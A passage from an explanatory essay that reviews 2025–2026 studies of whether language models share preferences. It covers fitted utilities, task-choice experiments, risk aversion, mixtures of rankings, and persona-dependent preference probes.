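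Their outcomes included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. If two models both want poverty to fall, they rank that outcome alike. If both want to receive a kayak, they share a preference only in the sense that Francis and Charles do, because each wants the kayak for itself. A single similarity measure over a list with both kinds of outcome mixes two of the earlier tests.

Critics have questioned whether the fitted numbers describe anything beyond answers to one kind of question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether one utility function, measured in money, fits a model's answers to different kinds of question. As the title indicates, the answers are not consistent. One difficulty is that a model can either choose between two options or score each one, and the choices and scores don't necessarily share a scale.

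Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Each of the 28 sets of utilities they fitted predicted more than 85% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then gave a model the same task twice, changing only what would happen if it succeeded. One outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Judges who didn't know which was which compared the two pieces of work. Across 8,400 comparisons, the work showed no reliable difference in quality.

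If a preference must influence an agent's choices, this result casts some doubt on whether the fitted rankings are preferences. But the models may not have believed that a good essay would help reduce global poverty. In that case, they could have had the preference and still seen no reason to try harder.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, avoid this problem by having twenty models from ten providers choose between tasks and then perform the task they chose.

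In one experiment, researchers gave a model two questions, and it wrote A or B on the first line and then answered the question it had picked. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, twenty in each of nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They based another twenty, which they called "leisure" questions, on what models write when they can write about anything. Each model chose one question from each of 900 pairs. In another experiment, each model chose one task from each of 720 pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, a collection grouped by industry. The researchers cut off these answers after 300 tokens without telling the models beforehand.

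Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions most, followed by requests to explain a concept or troubleshoot a problem. All twenty avoided requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements. Among the work tasks, the models tended to favour those from professional, scientific and technical services and to avoid those from real estate.

To compare two models, Wang and colleagues correlated the models' rankings. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

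| What the models ranked | Median correlation between two models |
|---|---|
| Ten types of question | 0.79 |
| 200 individual questions | 0.63 |
| Nine industries | 0.53 |
| 180 individual work tasks | 0.46 |

The models agreed more about types of question than about particular questions. For industries, some pairs of models had correlations that were near zero or slightly negative. Stronger models tended to agree with each other, as did weaker models.

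In these experiments, each model chose only what it would do itself, so two models share a preference in this study if each wants the same thing for itself. If two models had to divide a troubleshooting question and a request for a product recommendation between them, both would probably want the troubleshooting question. The experiments don't show whether either model cares what the other does.

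Two models may avoid real estate tasks for different reasons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that something correlated with their labels, rather than the labels themselves, could explain the choices. If one model dislikes real estate and another dislikes tasks with long spreadsheets, they will disagree about a real estate task without a spreadsheet.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how language models interpret choices that could have more than one reason. A model reads about a user who always chooses, for example, an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. It must then predict whether the user will choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. On average, nine models predicted the choice that matched the moral value only 30% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues treat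 the other answer as shallow, though the earlier choices fit both answers equally well. Anyone comparing two models by their choices faces the same ambiguity, and can reduce it only by offering options that separate the possible reasons.

The order of the options strongly affected some models' choices. Llama 3.3 70B would have taken the first of two work tasks it liked equally more than 99% of the time. The effect was generally smaller in models that reason before they answer. Wang and colleagues removed the effect from their rankings with a bonus like the one in the example above.

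Wang and colleagues didn't remove the effect of option order when they checked how often a model's choices among three options formed a cycle. Cycles were rarer in more capable models, which supports the finding of Mazeika and colleagues that coherence grows with scale. But a model that always picks the first option will produce a cycle in a quarter of all triplets if the order is random. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the largest order effects, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened only from −0.67 to −0.60 for questions. For work tasks, the remaining correlation was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

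Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all the models included, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for testing whether a model chooses coherently. But a model's habit of picking the first option is not evidence of which tasks it prefers, so it doesn't help show whether two models prefer the same tasks.

### Why models might agree

AI companies train their models on much of the same public text, then train them further to act as helpful assistants. Either stage could make different models prefer the same things.

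Wang and colleagues think the second stage doesn't easily explain some of the shared preferences. The models would rather answer leisure questions than questions that people actually ask. They also avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. By the fitted utilities, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. But Wang and colleagues had no access to versions of the models from before the second stage, so they couldn't test which stage produced these preferences.

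The AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* presents the coherence of models' choices as a challenge to the view that their outputs merely reflect biases in the training data. Coherence alone doesn't show that this view is wrong, because a model could learn a consistent ranking from text as easily as an inconsistent one.

Two models that agree because they learned from the same text still share a preference, just as two people can share a taste because they had the same parents. But their agreement is poor evidence that an agent with a different history would want the same things. Such agreement also differs from the instrumental convergence that Bostrom described.

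Agreement among models also depends on whether we compare the values they state or their behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and others, which found that models agree almost perfectly on the values they state, much more than people do, but often behave in ways that depart from those values. When Wang and colleagues let models write about anything, 84% of the essays were contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common subjects. When given a computer and some free time, the models did different things. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read news about astronomy.

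### Attitudes to risk

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with an expected return, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the return could vary. The models had to reply with a single token, A or B, so they couldn't reason first. For the seven models whose weights are public, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for A and B directly. For the other five, they mostly had to ask repeatedly and count the answers.

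They assumed that the utility of an investment is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means a stronger aversion to risk. This β was positive for all twelve models, but ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, a nearly fourfold difference. We can see what this means for two investments, A with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and B with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%.

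| Model | Utility of A | Utility of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 − 0.0031 × 125 = 4.6 | 10 − 0.0031 × 1,000 = 6.9 | B |
| Ministral 3 8B | 5 − 0.0114 × 125 = 3.6 | 10 − 0.0114 × 1,000 = −1.4 | A |

Neither model chooses very consistently. Leaving aside the effect of option order, the fitted formula predicts that Qwen3-8B would choose B about 67% of the time and Ministral 3 8B would choose A about 62% of the time.

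This comparison tests whether the models rank gambles alike. All twelve preferred an investment with a higher return and a lower risk to the alternative. They disagreed only when the higher return came with a higher risk, a trade-off like the one that divided the two people in the courier example. A study that offered only guaranteed sums of money would probably have found no difference between the models.

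The estimates differ even between models from the same firm. The estimate is 0.009 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. It is 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini.

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices were coherent enough to be represented by a utility function. When two choices implied a third, most models made the implied choice at least 95% of the time, and the lowest rate was 86%. The models did much worse on changes that should make no difference. When A and B were the same investment, most models almost always chose the same label, whereas an unbiased model would have chosen each label half the time. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by presenting each pair in both orders.

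Adding a third investment worse than the other two also changed the odds between the original two. The effect was largest in Gemma 4 31B, whose average score corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds. The model usually kept the same favourite, so its ranking was more stable than its fitted utilities. This is another reason to compare rankings rather than the sizes of the gaps between utilities.

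Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B further to give it a chosen attitude to risk. They aimed for a β of 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another. On new pairs of investments, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. A little more training can therefore give clearly different preferences to models that started with identical weights, and training could also make the preferences of models from different firms match.

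### More than one ordering

The Bradley–Terry formula treats inconsistent choices as noise around a single ranking. A language model may instead have several rankings and follow different ones on different occasions.

Suppose a model must give a coil of wire to a hospital, a school or a farm. It ranks them hospital, school, farm a third of the time; school, farm, hospital another third; and farm, hospital, school the rest of the time. It then chooses the hospital over the school, the school over the farm, and the farm over the hospital, each two thirds of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in elections in the eighteenth century.

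A single noisy ranking can't produce this pattern, at least if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for each option. If a model with such a ranking chose the hospital over the school two thirds of the time, and the school over the farm two thirds of the time, it would choose the hospital over the farm at least two thirds of the time (80% under the Bradley–Terry formula). The model with three rankings chooses the hospital over the farm only a third of the time.

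Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for violations of this rule. They asked seven models with public weights to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should kill. The last question comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each task had fifty items, and they presented every pair in both orders, with four wordings and random labels.

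The violations were too large to come from a single noisy ranking in nearly every combination of model and task. They remained when Chawla and colleagues looked only at answers to one wording in one order, so changes in wording and order can't be the whole explanation. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

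Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices. They also had to deal with refusals, since models asked a hard ethical question often decline to choose or say they are picking at random. Suppose a model refuses 40 times out of 100 and chooses X in 42 of the other 60 cases. If we ignore the refusals, it chooses X 70% of the time and the gap is 0.85. If we count each refusal as a coin toss, it chooses X 62% of the time and the gap falls to 0.49. Chawla and colleagues' formula includes a separate probability, α, that the model chooses at random:

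P(X over Y) = α/2 + (1 − α) × e^θ(X) / (e^θ(X) + e^θ(Y)).

With α at 0.4 and a gap of 0.85, the formula gives 62%, so it can account for the random answers without shrinking the gap. It still treats a refusal as having no content, though a model might refuse because it judges that nobody should make the choice.

The mixture usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did, which supports the idea of several rankings. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, so something else must explain any violations there. Chawla and colleagues say that they can't distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated between comparisons. Some of the rankings also have nothing to do with values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B's largest component ranks Denver 41st in population among the fifty cities, while two smaller ones rank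 it third.

Comparing models by their average choices can be misleading if each has several rankings. Suppose two models divide wire among a hospital, a school, a farm and a paperclip factory, and each picks one of its two rankings afresh for every question:

| Model | Half the time | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | Hospital, school, farm, factory | Farm, school, hospital, factory |
| Second | School, hospital, farm, factory | Farm, hospital, school, factory |

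Both models always choose any other option over the factory, and both split evenly on every other pair. Their average choices between pairs are identical, but they have no ranking in common. If we offer all four options at once, the first model never picks the school and the second never picks the hospital.

Questions about pairs can't reveal this difference, however many are asked, because the two models give the same answers at the same rates. Questions with three or more options could reveal it. Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and found that it usually recovered up to four rankings but couldn't tell these two models apart.

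Two models can also have the same component rankings but disagree on average. For example, if one model follows the ranking hospital, school, farm 80% of the time and its reverse 20% of the time, and another model follows the same two rankings with those percentages swapped, their average rankings are opposite. In the Moral Machine data, Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B agreed on average although some of their components disagreed, while DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B disagreed on average although some of their components agreed.

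The question of whom a car should kill is close to Nesov's test of verdicts, because it concerns what should be done in a situation rather than what the model prefers for itself. But it covers only a few situations, and the models didn't all agree even on those. The average rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, both made by Google, had a correlation of just 0.06. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking that protects children and pregnant women, similar to the one behind about 59% of human choices. It did not share the ranking behind another 26% of human choices, which protects doctors and executives.

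### The weights, the persona and the conversation

The same language model can write as different characters, which researchers call personas. It writes as a helpful assistant by default, but can write as a villain if the prompt asks for one. Each persona may choose differently, though so far we have treated the model as one agent.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked whether different personas use the same internal representation of what they prefer. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from a weighted sum of the model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

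The weights in this sum define a direction in activation space, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. To test whether it represents a task's value or just its subject, they compared harmful and harmless tasks on the same topics. The probe scored the harmful tasks 4.5 lower on average when Gemma was the default assistant, but 1.2 higher when a prompt gave it an evil persona. A similar probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text kept scoring the harmful tasks lower, so the text's content alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

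They also used the assistant's probe to predict the choices of other personas. For the evil persona, the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the persona's utilities. That is weak, but if the probe had only predicted what the assistant would like, we would expect a correlation close to −0.15, which is the correlation between the two personas' utilities. The pattern held for every pair among the seven personas they tested in Gemma.

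Gilg and colleagues then changed Gemma's activations directly by adding the preference vector while Gemma processed one task and subtracting it while Gemma processed the other. Across six personas, the probability of choosing a task rose from about 5% with the strongest push against it to about 95% with the strongest push towards it. So the vector influences choices, even in personas that weren't used to find it.

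The assistant and the evil persona share a program, since they run on the same weights, but they rank tasks differently. They also seem to share part of the mechanism that marks a task as good. The two networks we imagined earlier had the same activations but different scores, whereas these personas give something like the same score to different tasks.

The result may not extend far beyond personas created by prompts. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the probe for either persona, sadist or default assistant, predicted almost nothing about the other's preferences. Changing activations along the vector also didn't control Qwen's choices the way it controlled Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models might keep the preferences of different personas more separate.

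Whether two language models share a preference therefore depends on what we take the agent to be. If the preference belongs to the weights, the evil persona is part of the same agent. The weights have one policy, which includes choosing harmful tasks when the prompt asks for a villain, much as the maximiser's policy includes giving up its coil when the hospital offers ten. We would then have to compare two models' choices under many prompts. Wang and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster, and Chawla and colleagues mostly let the models answer as themselves, so on this view they sampled only a small part of each policy.

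If the preference belongs to the persona, those studies compared the default assistants of different companies. The assistants could agree about most tasks even if the same models would agree about very little when playing villains. On the related question of whose welfare might matter, Gilg and colleagues lean towards personas, because they think that welfare requires broadly consistent preferences and that a persona is more consistent than the whole model.

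Even a persona may be too broad a unit to assign preferences to. When Gilg and colleagues added a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the model became more likely to choose tasks about cheese, and the probe's scores shifted with its choices. We could say that the sentence gave the model a new preference that lasted for the conversation, or that the assistant always preferred to go along with what the user says about it and learned from the sentence what that required.

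We could use Nesov's test to separate these descriptions. We could ask the assistant, without the extra sentence, what a model told that it adores cheese should choose. If it answers "the task about cheese", the prompt changed only its epistemic state, not its verdict. We could also ask it what a model told to be evil should do. If the assistant says that such a model should refuse a harmful task, while the evil persona says that it should accept, they disagree about the same state, as the human and the maximiser do about the coil.
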